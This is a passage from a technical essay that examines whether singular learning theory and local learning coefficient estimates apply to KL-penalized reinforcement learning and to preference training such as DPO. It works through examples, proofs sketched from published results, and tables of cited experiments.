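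One case that fails is a fair coin with a model that allows only a 40% or a 60% chance of heads. Both options have the same expected loss, but each flip favors one of them by 0.41 in log-probability. After 10,000 flips, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 100, which favors one option by about 40, while the term λ log n is only about 9λ. Which option has the higher posterior probability therefore depends on chance, and the gap in log-probability typically grows like √n, much faster than log n.

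If the model contains the true distribution, the condition holds automatically. Every best setting then gives that same distribution, and for settings close to it, the KL divergence is about half the average squared log-ratio, so the two shrink together. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable the assumption is for real data. They also stress that the theory's conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and that many can be relaxed case by case.

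Even when a model contains the truth, the condition is guaranteed to hold only around the settings with the lowest loss. In the switch described above, the simple solution has a higher loss than the accurate one, so if the loss around the simple solution is degenerate, the condition has to be checked separately there. Elliott and colleagues state the same limit for their version of the theory.

None of these conditions specifies how large n must be. Watanabe's proofs do contain bounds for every n, according to Pepin Lehalleur, though he knew of nobody who had applied them.

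### Estimating the coefficient of a trained network

Exact values of λ are known for only a few kinds of model, so researchers estimate the LLC by sampling. They draw networks from the same kind of distribution around the trained weights w* as *Patterning in Practice* does for a reward model, with an inverse temperature t and a Gaussian pull towards w*. The estimate is

n · t · (average loss of the draws − loss at w*).

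The estimate is low if small changes to the parameters hardly raise the loss. In a regular model without the pull towards w*, each parameter adds 1/(2nt) to the average loss of the draws, so d parameters give an estimate of d/2, which is the correct value for a regular model. A direction in parameter space that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to the estimate.

The usual inverse temperature, t = 1/log n, comes from Watanabe's *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012), which proves that the average of n·L_n at this temperature matches the leading terms of the free energy. With a million data points, n·t is about 72,400. If the loss is 2.00 at the trained weights and averages 2.01 over the draws, the estimated LLC is 72,400 × 0.01, or about 724.

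The draws usually come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds Gaussian noise to gradient steps. SGLD computes each gradient on a small batch of data, so a step takes about as much computation as a step of ordinary training. This makes the method feasible for large networks.

Researchers can check the estimates on deep linear networks, which multiply weight matrices together with nothing nonlinear in between, because Miki Aoyagi derived exact coefficients for them. Lau and colleagues obtained accurate estimates in such networks with up to 100 million parameters. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) tested five sampling methods on these networks. With 10 million parameters, every method was accurate on average at some step size, but at the step sizes where plain SGLD was accurate, a significant fraction of its runs diverged. A variant that adapts the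 step size for each weight, as the RMSProp optimizer does, was accurate over a wider range of step sizes. When the step size was too large, this variant failed conspicuously, whereas plain SGLD could return plausible but wrong estimates.

No theorem explains this success. Hitchcock and Hoogland show that the standard convergence guarantees for SGLD assume gradients that grow no faster than linearly, a condition that fails for linear networks with more than one layer. The theorem behind the estimate also assumes a compact neighborhood, but the Gaussian term that pulls samples towards w* still allows them to land arbitrarily far away.

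Even with exact sampling, the estimate can be far from λ. For example, for a²b² on the square, with the expected loss in place of L_n, λ is 0.5, but the estimate is 0.36 at n = 1,000, 0.42 at a million and 0.45 at a billion. Convergence is slow because of the multiplicity. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) analyzes a toy model with multiplicity 2 and finds the same logarithmically slow convergence, with a result that depends on how tightly the draws are held near the center.

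In real language models, it is also hard to keep the samples near the trained weights. Ji and colleagues found that in Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, the standard sampler settings moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions. When they kept the samples close enough to preserve the predictions, the result reflected only the Gaussian pull toward the trained weights.

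Murfet told Filan that the absolute LLC estimates for language models are most likely wrong, but that he has more confidence that changes in the estimate, such as a jump during training, reflect something real. This is reasonable if the error stays roughly constant, because it then cancels when one estimate is subtracted from another. But the error isn't always constant. In Hitchcock and Hoogland's smaller networks, plain SGLD was accurate at less degenerate solutions but underestimated the LLC at the most degenerate ones. If a network moved from one of the most degenerate solutions to a less degenerate one, its LLC would rise, but the estimate would exaggerate the increase.

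## Does singular learning theory apply to KL-penalized reinforcement learning?

Singular learning theory describes posteriors over weights, but the formula for π* gives a posterior over responses, so the theory does not apply to the formula alone. However, the KL-penalized objective is also a function of the weights, and in that form it meets most of the theory's requirements.

### The posterior over responses

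The distribution π*(y|x) assigns probabilities to texts rather than weights, so there is no volume of near-optimal weights to measure. It also has no sample size. The closest thing to one is 1/β, because halving β is equivalent to counting the same evidence twice, but the developer sets β, and 1/β doesn't grow during training.

Suppose we let 1/β stand in for n anyway. By the free energy formula, minus the log of the normalizing constant should then contain the term λ log(1/β). In the shop example, Z is 0.7 + 0.2·exp(1/β) + 0.1·exp(2/β), so for small β

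−log Z ≈ −2/β + 2.30.

The term −2/β comes from the reward of the complete answer, and 2.30 is minus the log of its prior probability, 0.1. At β = 0.1, the error of this approximation is below 0.0001. The approximation has no log(1/β) term, so λ would be zero. The best of a finite number of responses keeps the same share of the prior, however strictly we define "near-optimal". A robot choosing from a continuous range of movements could have a positive λ, but it would describe the space of movements rather than the robot's network.

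The posterior over responses, π*, also doesn't depend on the network used to represent it. Take two prompts, each with two possible responses, A and B. One network has two weights, u₁ and u₂, which shift the log-odds of A on the two prompts from their reference values. Another has three weights and shifts the log-odds by ab₁ on one prompt and ab₂ on the other, like a tiny LoRA. Both networks can produce any pair of shifts. If A and B have equal rewards, π* is the reference policy and the optimal shifts are zero. Near the optimum, the excess loss behaves like u₁² + u₂² for the first network and a²(b₁² + b₂²) for the second. Watanabe's rules for sums and products give learning coefficients λ of 1 and 1/2, respectively. Since the two networks have the same π* but different learning coefficients, π* alone cannot determine λ.

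### The learning coefficient of the objective

As a function of the weights, the KL-penalized objective is

β · E[log Z(x)] − β · E[KL(π_w||π*)],

where E averages over prompts. The first term doesn't depend on w, so maximizing the objective means minimizing β·KL(π_w||π*). If the network can represent π*, the lowest value is zero, and every w with π_w = π* attains it. If the policy is also analytic in w and the weights stay in a compact set, the volume of near-optimal weights follows a power law, and the objective has a learning coefficient. The factor β rescales the loss and doesn't affect the exponent.

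Most known values of λ come from density estimation, in which a model learns a distribution from samples. If π* is the true distribution, the excess loss in density estimation is KL(π*||π_w), whereas KL-penalized training minimizes KL(π_w||π*). The two divergences have the same learning coefficient if the log-ratio between π_w and π* is bounded. This claim is derived from two published results and is not itself a published theorem.

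*f-divergence Inequalities* (2015) proves fairly tight bounds on the ratio between the two divergences when neither distribution assigns any outcome more than a fixed multiple of the probability the other does.

| Largest multiple | Lowest ratio of the two divergences | Highest ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2.72 | 0.72 | 1.39 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 2.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.17 | 5.96 |

The other is a comparison rule in Watanabe's 2022 review. If two excess losses share the same prior and the first is never more than a constant c times the second, the first has a learning coefficient no larger than the second's. This is because every w with a second loss below ε has a first loss below cε, so the first loss has at least as much near-optimal volume. Here each divergence is at most a constant times the other, so the rule applies in both directions and the coefficients are equal. The multiplicities are equal too,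 because the volumes agree up to constants.

So, for a given network and prior over its weights, KL-penalized training has the same learning coefficient as supervised fine-tuning on texts drawn from π*.

The bounded log-ratio is a mild requirement for an ordinary language model. A softmax output, which turns scores into probabilities, gives every token a probability above zero, so the log-ratios are bounded if the weights are bounded and responses have a maximum length. The bound can be very large. If the two policies can differ by a factor of 2 on each of 1,000 tokens, the probabilities they give a response can differ by a factor of 2^1000, and one divergence can be nearly 700 times the other. This doesn't change λ, because the ratio of the divergences approaches 1 near the optimum.

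The requirement fails if the policy cuts off unlikely tokens. KL(π*||π_w) is then infinite, although KL(π_w||π*) may be finite. It also fails if the target gives some responses zero probability, such as any text containing a curse word. A softmax network always gives such texts some probability, so KL(π_w||π*) is infinite for every w and there is no finite loss to analyze.

The equality applies only to solutions that reach π*. In the earlier example with two good phrasings, the two directions of the KL divergence ranked two imperfect policies differently. Posteriors built on the two directions could therefore favor different intermediate solutions before reaching π*.

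### Where the reference policy goes

In a posterior over weights, the reference policy is part of the loss, as it is in DPO. The prior is a separate function φ(w), which the KL-penalized objective doesn't specify.

A prior over weights is also harder to judge than a prior over responses. A developer can read samples from the reference policy to see which responses are likely under it. In his 2024 review, Watanabe argues that the individual weights of a singular model have no concrete meaning, so nobody can derive a prior over them from knowledge of the problem. He recommends treating the prior as part of the model and judging it by how well the model performs. Starting training at the reference model's weights doesn't provide a prior, since a starting point is not a distribution.

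*Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) guarantees that the model contains π* by using policies proportional to π_ref·exp(r/β), where the reward r is linear in the parameters. But a linear reward also removes the singularities that make singular learning theory interesting. The excess loss is then quadratic near the optimum, and λ is half the number of independent directions in which the parameters change the policy, as in classical statistics.

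### A free energy theorem for reinforcement learning

Defining a posterior over a policy's weights requires data as well as a loss. Elliott and colleagues construct such a posterior for reinforcement learning in a paper first released in January 2026 and revised in November. Their unit of data is a trajectory τ, the full record of one episode. Its regret g(τ) is the best expected return from the starting state minus the return the agent got. The regret of a policy, G(w), is the average of g over the trajectories it produces.

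Trajectories come from the policy in use when they were sampled, usually one from earlier in training, so a plain average of their regrets measures the regret of those policies, not of the candidate w. Importance weighting corrects this by multiplying each regret by the trajectory's probability under the candidate divided by its probability under the policy that produced it.

Suppose an old policy chose actions A and B equally often, and that A has a regret of 0 and B has a regret of 1. We want to estimate from this data the regret of a candidate policy that chooses A 90% of the time. Each A in the data gets a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each B gets a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. Half the data are B, so the weighted average regret is 0.5 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.1, which is the candidate's true regret. The weights depend only on the two policies' action probabilities, because the environment's probabilities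 cancel.

With G_n(w) for the weighted average over n trajectories, the posterior is the Gibbs posterior proportional to

φ(w) · exp(−n·t·G_n(w)).

Elliott and colleagues prove that Watanabe's free energy formula holds for this posterior in a small region around a solution w₀. The first term becomes n·t·G_n(w₀), and λ is the learning coefficient of the regret. They also prove that the usual way of estimating λ applies here. The trajectories are independent but come from different distributions, so the proof uses a version of the central limit theorem that doesn't require identical distributions.

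The main assumption is that no trajectory the agent could produce has a higher return than the best expected return from its starting state. This fails, for example, when the best available action gives a return of 0 or 2 with equal probability. The best expected return is then 1, so every trajectory with a return of 2 has a regret of −1. The assumption holds if the environment is deterministic and the model contains an optimal policy, because for any given trajectory, some policy could produce it every time. The November revision corrects an error that Edmund Lau found in the original formulation of this assumption.

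The assumption makes the noise vanish at the optimum. An optimal policy has an average regret of zero, and an average of non-negative numbers is zero only if the numbers are all zero. Close to the optimum, suppose the weighted regret of a single trajectory lies between 0 and some constant B. Its square is then at most B times the regret itself, so

average of (weighted regret)² ≤ B · G(w).

This is the relatively finite variance condition, which the theory otherwise has to assume when the model may not contain the truth.

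The argument doesn't work at a local minimum where the regret is above zero, because individual trajectories there can have different regrets that happen to average out. The theorem then requires relatively finite variance as an extra condition, which has to be checked at a degenerate minimum. This limits the theorem where it would be most interesting, since the plateaus of half-trained agents may be such minima. A version of the formula that uses the true regret G instead of the estimate G_n doesn't need this condition.

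The theorem differs from real training in other ways too. In a problem with a single best action, a softmax network with bounded weights can't represent an optimal policy, for the same reason as in the earlier example of a coin that always lands heads. The proof also assumes that the policies used to collect data converge to one that isn't optimal. In training, they move towards the optimum, where some trajectories become very rare and their importance weights can become very large.

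### Three stages in a gridworld

Elliott and colleagues then trained a network to see whether gradient descent behaves as the posterior would. The network controls a mouse in an 11-by-11 grid. The mouse gets a reward of 1 when it finds the cheese, discounted by 2% for each extra step. In 60% of the episodes the cheese is in a random cell, and in the others it is in the top-left corner. The network learned without a KL penalty by REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes actions more probable in proportion to the return that follows them. The environment has only 14,520 states, few enough to calculate any policy's regret exactly.

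In most of the 25 runs, the policy passed through three stages with quick transitions between them.

| Stage | Behavior | Mean LLC estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability | 28 | 6 |
| 2 | Takes a shortest path to the corner, through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 | 47 |
| 3 | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

At each transition the regret fell sharply and the LLC estimate rose. The theory predicts this order, from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret. Elliott and colleagues chose the settings that gave two transitions most often and detected all three stages in 23 of the 25 runs. The runs skipped stage 2 when the cheese was in a random cell 70% of the time and the discount was 1% per step. The theory permits this because an intermediate solution may never have the lowest free energy.

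The estimates are large enough to warrant caution. The estimator multiplied the average excess regret of the sampled networks by 1,000, so an estimate of 329 means that these networks lost about 0.33 of return on average, out of a maximum of 1. The learning coefficient describes the limit of tiny losses, and this loss is much larger. A good policy also has more return to lose than a poor one, which could by itself raise the estimate as the regret falls.

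Elliott and colleagues tested a version of this worry, that the estimate is just a linear function of the regret, and clearly rejected it using the 23 runs (p = 0.0001). That test doesn't rule out a nonlinear relationship. Better evidence comes from the later part of stage 3, where the estimate slowly declined although the policy and its regret hardly changed. They also measured the regret only with the cheese in the corner, where the stage 2 and stage 3 policies are equally good. The estimate was much noisier, but it still often jumped or changed slope at the transition between those stages. So the estimate reflects something about the weights that the regret doesn't, and its rise from stage to stage is more believable than its values.

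The experiment does not test the theory's prediction of when transitions should happen. The time of the move from stage 1 to stage 2 followed a linear formula in the settings tested, with an R² of 0.993, but that formula was fitted by regression, not derived from the theory's critical sample size. Elliott and colleagues treat the number of trajectories seen so far as n, without proving that gradient descent follows the posterior.

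### From regret to the KL-penalized loss

A language model writing on its own meets the requirement of a deterministic environment. But the theorem gives each trajectory a fixed regret, whereas under a KL penalty the loss of a response is

β log(π_w(y|x) / π*(y|x)).

The average of this quantity over the policy's own responses is β·KL(π_w||π*). But the loss of a single response depends on w, and it is negative whenever the policy gives the response less probability than π* does. Negative losses violate the theorem's main assumption. In the shop example at β = 1, the untrained reference policy has a loss of 0.68 on the vague answer, −0.32 on the correct one and −1.32 on the complete one.

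Without the penalty, the loss of each response would again be a fixed, non-negative number (2 minus the reward, in this example). But the optimum would then be to give the complete answer every time, instead of π*. The KL-penalized optimum π* is stochastic, and no fixed non-negative regret can make a stochastic policy the only optimum, because any mixture of zero-regret responses is equally good.

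Even so, the noise vanishes at the optimum here too, because when π_w = π*, the log-ratio is zero for every response and so every data point has zero loss. The same is true of ordinary density estimation. Elliott and colleagues point out that density estimation also violates their sign assumption, because log-likelihood ratios can be positive or negative, and that it relies on Watanabe's relatively finite variance condition instead.

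We can check that condition directly if the model contains π*. Suppose the responses come from a policy π_b, the ratio π_w/π_b is never more than B, and the log-ratio between π_w and π* stays between −M and M. The importance-weighted loss of a response is (π_w/π_b) · β log(π_w/π*), and

average of its square ≤ B · β² · E[(log(π_w/π*))²],

where E averages over responses from π_w.

It remains to compare the squared log-ratio with the divergence. Let s be log(π*/π_w). The probabilities in π* add up to 1, so the average of e^s under π_w is 1, and KL(π_w||π*) equals the average of e^s − 1 − s. That function is about s²/2 near zero, and for s between −M and M it is at least

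s² · (e^(−M) − 1 + M) / M².

At M = 1 the factor multiplying s² is 0.37, so the average squared log-ratio is at most 2.7 times the divergence. The average squared loss is then at most 2.7·B·β times the excess loss, so relatively finite variance holds. For the reference policy in the shop example, the average squared log-ratio is 0.52 and the divergence is 0.28, a ratio of 1.8.

The argument also does not depend on knowing Z(x). Omitting it changes the difference between the loss and its value at the optimum by a term proportional to π_w − π*. The mean square of this term is also at most a constant times the divergence.

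Two results suggest that the rest of the proof would hold. Elliott and colleagues show that relatively finite variance makes it possible to factor the noisy loss as Watanabe's argument requires. Watanabe introduces the problem for any analytic loss whose average is non-negative, and gives the log-likelihood ratio as the typical example. If the responses come from one fixed policy, such as π_ref, they are independent draws from a single distribution, which is the standard setting. The free energy formula should then hold for a Gibbs posterior over w built from the importance-weighted KL loss. This is again a derivation, not a published theorem, and a full proof would have to check the technical conditions on the weighted loss.

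In one way the KL penalty makes the theory easier to apply. Since π* gives some probability to every response that the reference policy can produce, a softmax network doesn't need infinite weights to reach it, and the importance weights stay bounded at the optimum. For example, suppose a policy has one weight a and chooses between two responses, A with probability σ(a) and B otherwise. A has reward 1, B has reward 0, and the reference policy chooses them equally often. At β = 1 the best value is a = 1, the excess loss is quadratic around it, and the learning coefficient λ is 1/2. Without the penalty, raising a always lowers the regret. If we cap a, the optimum is at the cap, the regret rises in proportion to the distance from it, and λ = 1. The learning coefficient of the penalized objective may therefore be the wrong one for the many recent recipes that omit the penalty.

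### If the network cannot represent π*

All of this requires some setting of the weights to give π* exactly, which is a strong assumption for a language model. To reproduce π*, the network would have to multiply the reference probability of each next token by the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's possible continuations. For a hard math problem, this amounts to computing, at every token, how likely the reference policy is to reach the right answer.

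Watanabe notes that relatively finite variance generally fails when the model is singular and doesn't contain the truth, and that the free energy then behaves differently. KL-penalized training can easily produce such a case because it is mode-seeking. In the earlier example with two good phrasings and a wrong answer, suppose the network can put 98% on either good phrasing and 1% on each of the other two responses, but can't get any closer to π*. The two resulting policies have the same divergence from π* but usually produce different phrasings.

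Chance then determines which of the two policies gets more of the posterior, as it did for the fair coin with a model that allowed only a 40% or a 60% chance of heads. If 10,000 responses are sampled from a policy that gives each of the three possible responses probability 1/3, the difference between the two policies' total losses at β = 1 has a standard deviation of about 176, which can easily be much larger than the λ log n term. The formula may still hold near each policy separately, but we can't use it to predict which one gets more of the posterior. Elliott and colleagues mention an example by Nagayasu and Watanabe in which a similar lack of uniqueness adds a more significant term to the free energy, and suggest building on it to relax their own assumption.

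### What the sample size counts

In this posterior, n is the number of responses that the reward model has scored, not the number of human comparisons used to train it. As n grows, the posterior concentrates on the policies that score best under the frozen reward model, even where that model is wrong.

The effect of a reward-model error depends on β. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024) combines the lost reward and the KL penalty into a divergence from π*. Its test case has two responses with rewards 1/2 and 1/2 + c. If the reference policy gives both responses equal probability and the reward model scores them equally, the resulting policy falls short of the true optimum by about c²/(8β) when c is small compared with β. For c = 0.2, the shortfall is 0.005 at β = 1 and about 0.04 at β = 0.1. Scoring more responses with the same reward model doesn't reduce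 the shortfall.

The scale of the loss also makes timing hard to predict. Doubling both the rewards and β leaves π* and the learning coefficient unchanged, but it doubles every excess loss, β·KL(π_w||π*), which has the same effect on the posterior as doubling t. In the earlier example, doubling the loss moves the switch between the simple and accurate solutions from about 1,460 data points to about 650. A reward has no natural scale, unlike a log-likelihood, which comes from a probability model of the data. Setting t = 1/β would remove the ambiguity by turning the loss into the KL divergence itself, but nothing in the training procedure determines that value.

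## Does singular learning theory apply to training on preference comparisons?

Reward-model training and DPO both give each preference label a probability that depends on the network's weights. Given a prior over those weights, singular learning theory applies to both methods as it does to a spam classifier, provided the theory's conditions hold. Preference data can violate several of those conditions.

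### Comparisons as a classification problem

Let h_w be the reward gap that a network with weights w assigns to a pair of responses, using implicit rewards in the case of DPO. The network then predicts that a labeler prefers the first response with probability σ(h_w). If developers draw n pairs independently from a fixed distribution and labelers judge them independently, the excess loss is

K(w) = average over pairs of KL(true label probabilities || label probabilities under w),

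and the free energy formula applies in its standard form. The prediction result applies too, with an excess error of about λ/n on the next label.

None of this uses the KL-penalized objective or the reward-tilted policy's resemblance to a posterior. The reference policy and β appear only in the formula that computes the gap from the weights. The DPO loss would be the same likelihood, with the same learning coefficient, even if nobody had ever connected it with reinforcement learning.

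The same labels can lead to different learning coefficients in different networks. In the older route, the labels define a posterior over the reward model's weights, while in DPO they define one over the policy's weights. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) compares the two routes by giving the reward model and the policy separate families of functions, each with its own number of parameters.

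If all gaps lie between −M and M, K(w) is at least ½σ(M)σ(−M) times the average squared difference between h_w and the true gap, and at most 1/8 times that average. For M = 2, the lower factor is about 0.05. So λ depends on the network, the prior, the true gaps and which pairs can occur, but not on how often each pair occurs. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) verifies Watanabe's conditions for a model with a similar structure, in which the data depend on the parameters only through a polynomial map. The best parameters in that model are all those that the map sends to the true value. For preference labels, the corresponding map sends the weights to the reward gaps of the compared pairs.

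### A low coefficient from missing comparisons

Suppose the shop chatbot's policy has one free logit (a score that softmax turns into a probability) for each of its three answers. Adding the same number to all three logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the distribution can vary in only two independent directions. Supervised fine-tuning on texts drawn from π* constrains both, so λ = 1.

Now suppose labelers compare only the vague answer with the complete one, and the true reward gap between them is 2. Near the optimum, the excess loss is about 0.05 · (h_w − 2)², which constrains one direction, so λ = 1/2.

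This lower coefficient doesn't mean that the labels produced a simpler policy. They contain no information about the merely correct answer, so the posterior leaves that answer's logit wherever the prior put it. If the prior allows that logit to be up to 5 above or below its optimal value, the posterior includes policies that give the correct answer anywhere from 0.3% to 98% of the time, however many labels are collected. The small prediction error λ/n is accurate, but only for labels on the one pair that people compared.

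*Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* treats the responses to a prompt as points in a graph, with a line between any two that labelers compare. With free logits,

λ = (number of responses − number of separate pieces of the graph) / 2.

For 1,000 responses compared in 500 separate pairs, λ is 250. If enough comparisons link all the responses together, it is 499.5.

More generally, the learning coefficient of the preference loss is no larger than that of the KL-penalized objective for the same network and prior. This holds when the Bradley–Terry model is right, the network can represent π*, the set of responses is finite and the log-ratios are bounded. Weights that give every response nearly the right probability also give every pair nearly the right gap, so K(w) is at most a constant times KL(π_w||π*), and the inequality between the coefficients follows by Watanabe's comparison rule.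 The coefficients are equal if the comparisons link all the responses to each prompt, because the gaps then determine the policy. This argument follows from published results, but its conclusion is not itself a published theorem.

### Where the probability goes

Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that DPO's best policy is never unique when some responses go uncompared. The loss stays the same if one scales down the probabilities of all the compared responses to a prompt by the same factor and distributes the remaining probability among the other responses in any way. They describe the result as a flat plateau for optimization.

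A real network doesn't have a free logit for every response, so training on one pair also changes the probabilities of other responses. When Kim and colleagues took one gradient step on a single pair, the preferred response became more probable and the rejected one less probable. When they took a step on a whole dataset, many preferred responses became less probable. They attribute this partly to similarities in meaning between responses. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the probabilities of both preferred and rejected responses also fall on test data.

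*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) examines where the probability goes when preference training makes the preferred answer less likely. In its simplest experiments, which trained a model on a single prompt with one-word answers, the probability of the preferred word fell in every run, by between 0.21 and 0.96.

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred word | Some words that gained |
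|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | variants of Yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | variants of Yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

A preferred answer can safely lose probability to another spelling of the same word, but not to the opposite answer. In a larger experiment, Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer some refusals of unsafe requests over others, and its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. They attribute the drop to pairs whose two responses have similar representations inside the model. Removing those pairs from the training data largely prevented it.

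The label likelihood does not penalize any of these outcomes, and the learning coefficient of the preference loss can't reveal them. A researcher could estimate the coefficient again at the same weights, using the divergence from the trained policy over whole responses as the loss. A much higher second estimate would mean that the labels leave much of the policy undetermined.

### Labels that all favor one side

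If every labeler prefers y to y′, the label should have probability 1, but σ(h) approaches 1 only as the gap goes to infinity. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that the best policy then gives y′ zero probability for every value of β, so the KL penalty has no effect on such a pair.

They add that small samples can produce the same result by chance. If 80% of people prefer y, three labelers will all choose it about half the time. A pair with only one label is always one-sided.

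For singular learning theory, it matters whether everyone prefers the same response or only the sampled labels agree. If 80% of people prefer y, the expected loss has a minimum at a gap of 1.39. The best fit to three labels that all prefer y is still an infinite gap, but a prior keeps the posterior in a sensible range. With a Gaussian prior of standard deviation 2 on the gap, the posterior peaks at about 1.8, and further labels will move it towards 1.39.

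If people are unanimous, even the expected loss has no minimum at a finite gap, and more data shift the posterior toward larger gaps. The posterior's behavior then depends on the prior, as a single pair with gap g shows.

| Prior on g | Growth of the free energy beyond the loss term |
|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 10 | log n |
| Proportional to exp(−g/2) for positive g | ½ log n |
| Gaussian with standard deviation 2 | (log n)²/8 |

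In the first row, λ is 1, but the formula holds only when n is well above 22,000, because the loss is almost flat near the cap. The best gap is also at the edge of the allowed range, whereas *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* assumes the best setting is in the interior. In the second row, λ is the rate at which the prior falls off, and in the third row there is no λ.

Human labelers often disagree substantially, as OpenAI's contractors did. But in the synthetic data for Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, the larger model's response is always labeled as the preferred one, so the labels are completely one-sided for a network that can tell the two models' writing apart.

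In practice, the gap usually stops growing. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues observe that reward models tend to underfit such labels, which they think makes reinforcement learning more robust than DPO. They designed IPO to keep the target gap finite. Developers can also stop training early, but the result then depends on when they stop and is no longer described by a minimum of the loss.

### Labelers who disagree systematically

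Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues define the preference probability as the share of people who prefer one response over another, so the randomness comes from the choice of labeler. Different groups of labelers can then produce probabilities that no single reward function reproduces.

Suppose 60% of labelers always prefer shorter answers and 40% always prefer longer ones. In a comparison between any two of a short, a medium and a long answer, the shorter one wins 60% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 60% preference for short over medium and for medium over long implies a 69% preference for short over long. If all three pairs are equally common, the best fit predicts 63% for short over long and 57% for the other two pairs. If labelers almost always compare short with long, it predicts 60% for that pair and 55% for the other two. The fitted reward therefore depends on the mix of pairs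 as well as on people's preferences.

IPO's target also changes with the distribution that supplies the competing responses, as *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) explains.

When the model doesn't contain the truth, the free energy formula also requires relatively finite variance. Watanabe (2010), in *Asymptotic learning curve and renormalizable condition in statistical learning theory*, derives this from another condition. For weights w near the best ones, the excess loss must be at least a positive constant times the KL divergence between the best distribution in the model and the one under w, so changing the weights can't alter the predictions much while barely raising the loss. He calls problems that meet this condition renormalizable. Regular models always meet it, but a singular model that doesn't contain the truth may not.

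Systematic disagreement need not break this condition. Suppose the network can produce any reward function whose gaps lie between −M and M, and let h₀ be the best-fitting gaps. The average of two such reward functions is another one, so the network can move in a straight line from h₀ towards any other available h_w, and the loss can't initially fall along the way. The curvature of the logistic loss then gives

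excess loss ≥ ½ · σ(M)σ(−M) · average of (h_w − h₀)².

Changing a gap by some amount changes the log-probability of a label by at most that amount. Therefore

average of (log-ratio)² ≤ [2/(σ(M)σ(−M))] · excess loss.

For M = 2 the constant is 19, so the condition called relatively finite variance holds. With a flexible enough network, the theory can therefore describe how the posterior concentrates around the best Bradley–Terry approximation, even though the Bradley–Terry model is wrong. The theory can't be used to judge whether that approximation fairly summarizes what people want.

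### A policy family that is too small

The argument above works only if the network can produce every reward function, or at least a set of them that is closed under averaging. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) proves that when the policies are more limited than that, DPO finds the available implicit reward closest to the true one. Closeness is measured by the KL divergence between label probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often it occurs.

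In their example, three responses have rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The reference policy chooses them equally often, and the policy gives them probabilities in the proportions e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, where θ is its only parameter. Making either of the top two responses more likely therefore makes the other less likely. The implicit reward of the second-best response exceeds that of the worst by βθ, so comparisons between these two push θ up, which makes the best response less likely. At β = 1, with unlimited labels and perfect optimization, the solutions are as follows.

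| Pairs compared | θ | Probability of second-best | Probability of best | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 0 | 33% | 33% | 2.00 |
| Best with second-best | −0.5 | 19% | 51% | 2.20 |
| Best with worst | −2 | 2% | 87% | 2.75 |
| All three equally often | −0.43 | 21% | 48% | 2.17 |
| Second-best with worst | 1 | 67% | 9% | 1.85 |
| *KL-penalized optimum in this family* | −1.0 | 9% | 66% | 2.42 |

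In the row that compares second-best with worst, DPO leaves the policy worse than it was before training. Gopalan and colleagues show that this also happens when the other pairs are present but rare. Reinforcement learning with an accurate reward model would reach the result in the last row regardless of which pairs the labelers saw.

The implicit rewards in this example lie on a straight line, so the variance condition holds. The learning coefficient is 1/2 for every mix of pairs. The posterior concentrates as smoothly on a policy that has lost reward as on one that has gained it.

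The proposed remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of every response in the data. It restricts these numbers to combinations that would leave the KL-penalized optimum unchanged, at least for small changes to the policy. The numbers absorb the part of the true reward that the policy can't express, so that part no longer distorts θ. For large β, the result is provably close to the KL-penalized optimum.

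AuxDPO ranked preferred answers above rejected ones more accurately than DPO in all 12 comparisons, across three models and two benchmarks. The largest differences came from models trained on one dataset and tested on another. On RewardBench 2, DPO raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B by 14% relative to the starting model and AuxDPO by 32%. For Qwen3-0.6B, DPO lowered accuracy by 8% and AuxDPO raised it by 18%. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote its own answers to MMLU-Pro questions, it got 25% right before training. After training on other data, it got 27% right with DPO and 39% with AuxDPO.

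AuxDPO's two extra numbers per labeled pair could also help by absorbing noisy labels, so these gains don't prove that a limited policy family was the problem. AuxDPO also did significantly better than DPO when only a small adapter or the last layer was trainable, which is better evidence because the policy family is smallest in those cases. Standard singular learning theory doesn't cover AuxDPO, because the theory assumes a fixed parameter space and AuxDPO's number of parameters grows with n.

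Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make a different criticism in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, arguing that DPO is equivalent to reinforcement learning only if π* gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. In the shop example at β = 2, the optimal policy fails this condition because it gives the vague answer 54% of the time and the complete one 21%, although 88% of labelers prefer the complete answer. But its implicit reward gap is still 2, so it predicts the 88% preference rate exactly and is the best fit under DPO. The likelihood can therefore be correct without their condition. They are right that a falling DPO loss doesn't guarantee that the policy will produce the preferred response more often than the rejected one.

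### What the theory can still say about a wrong model

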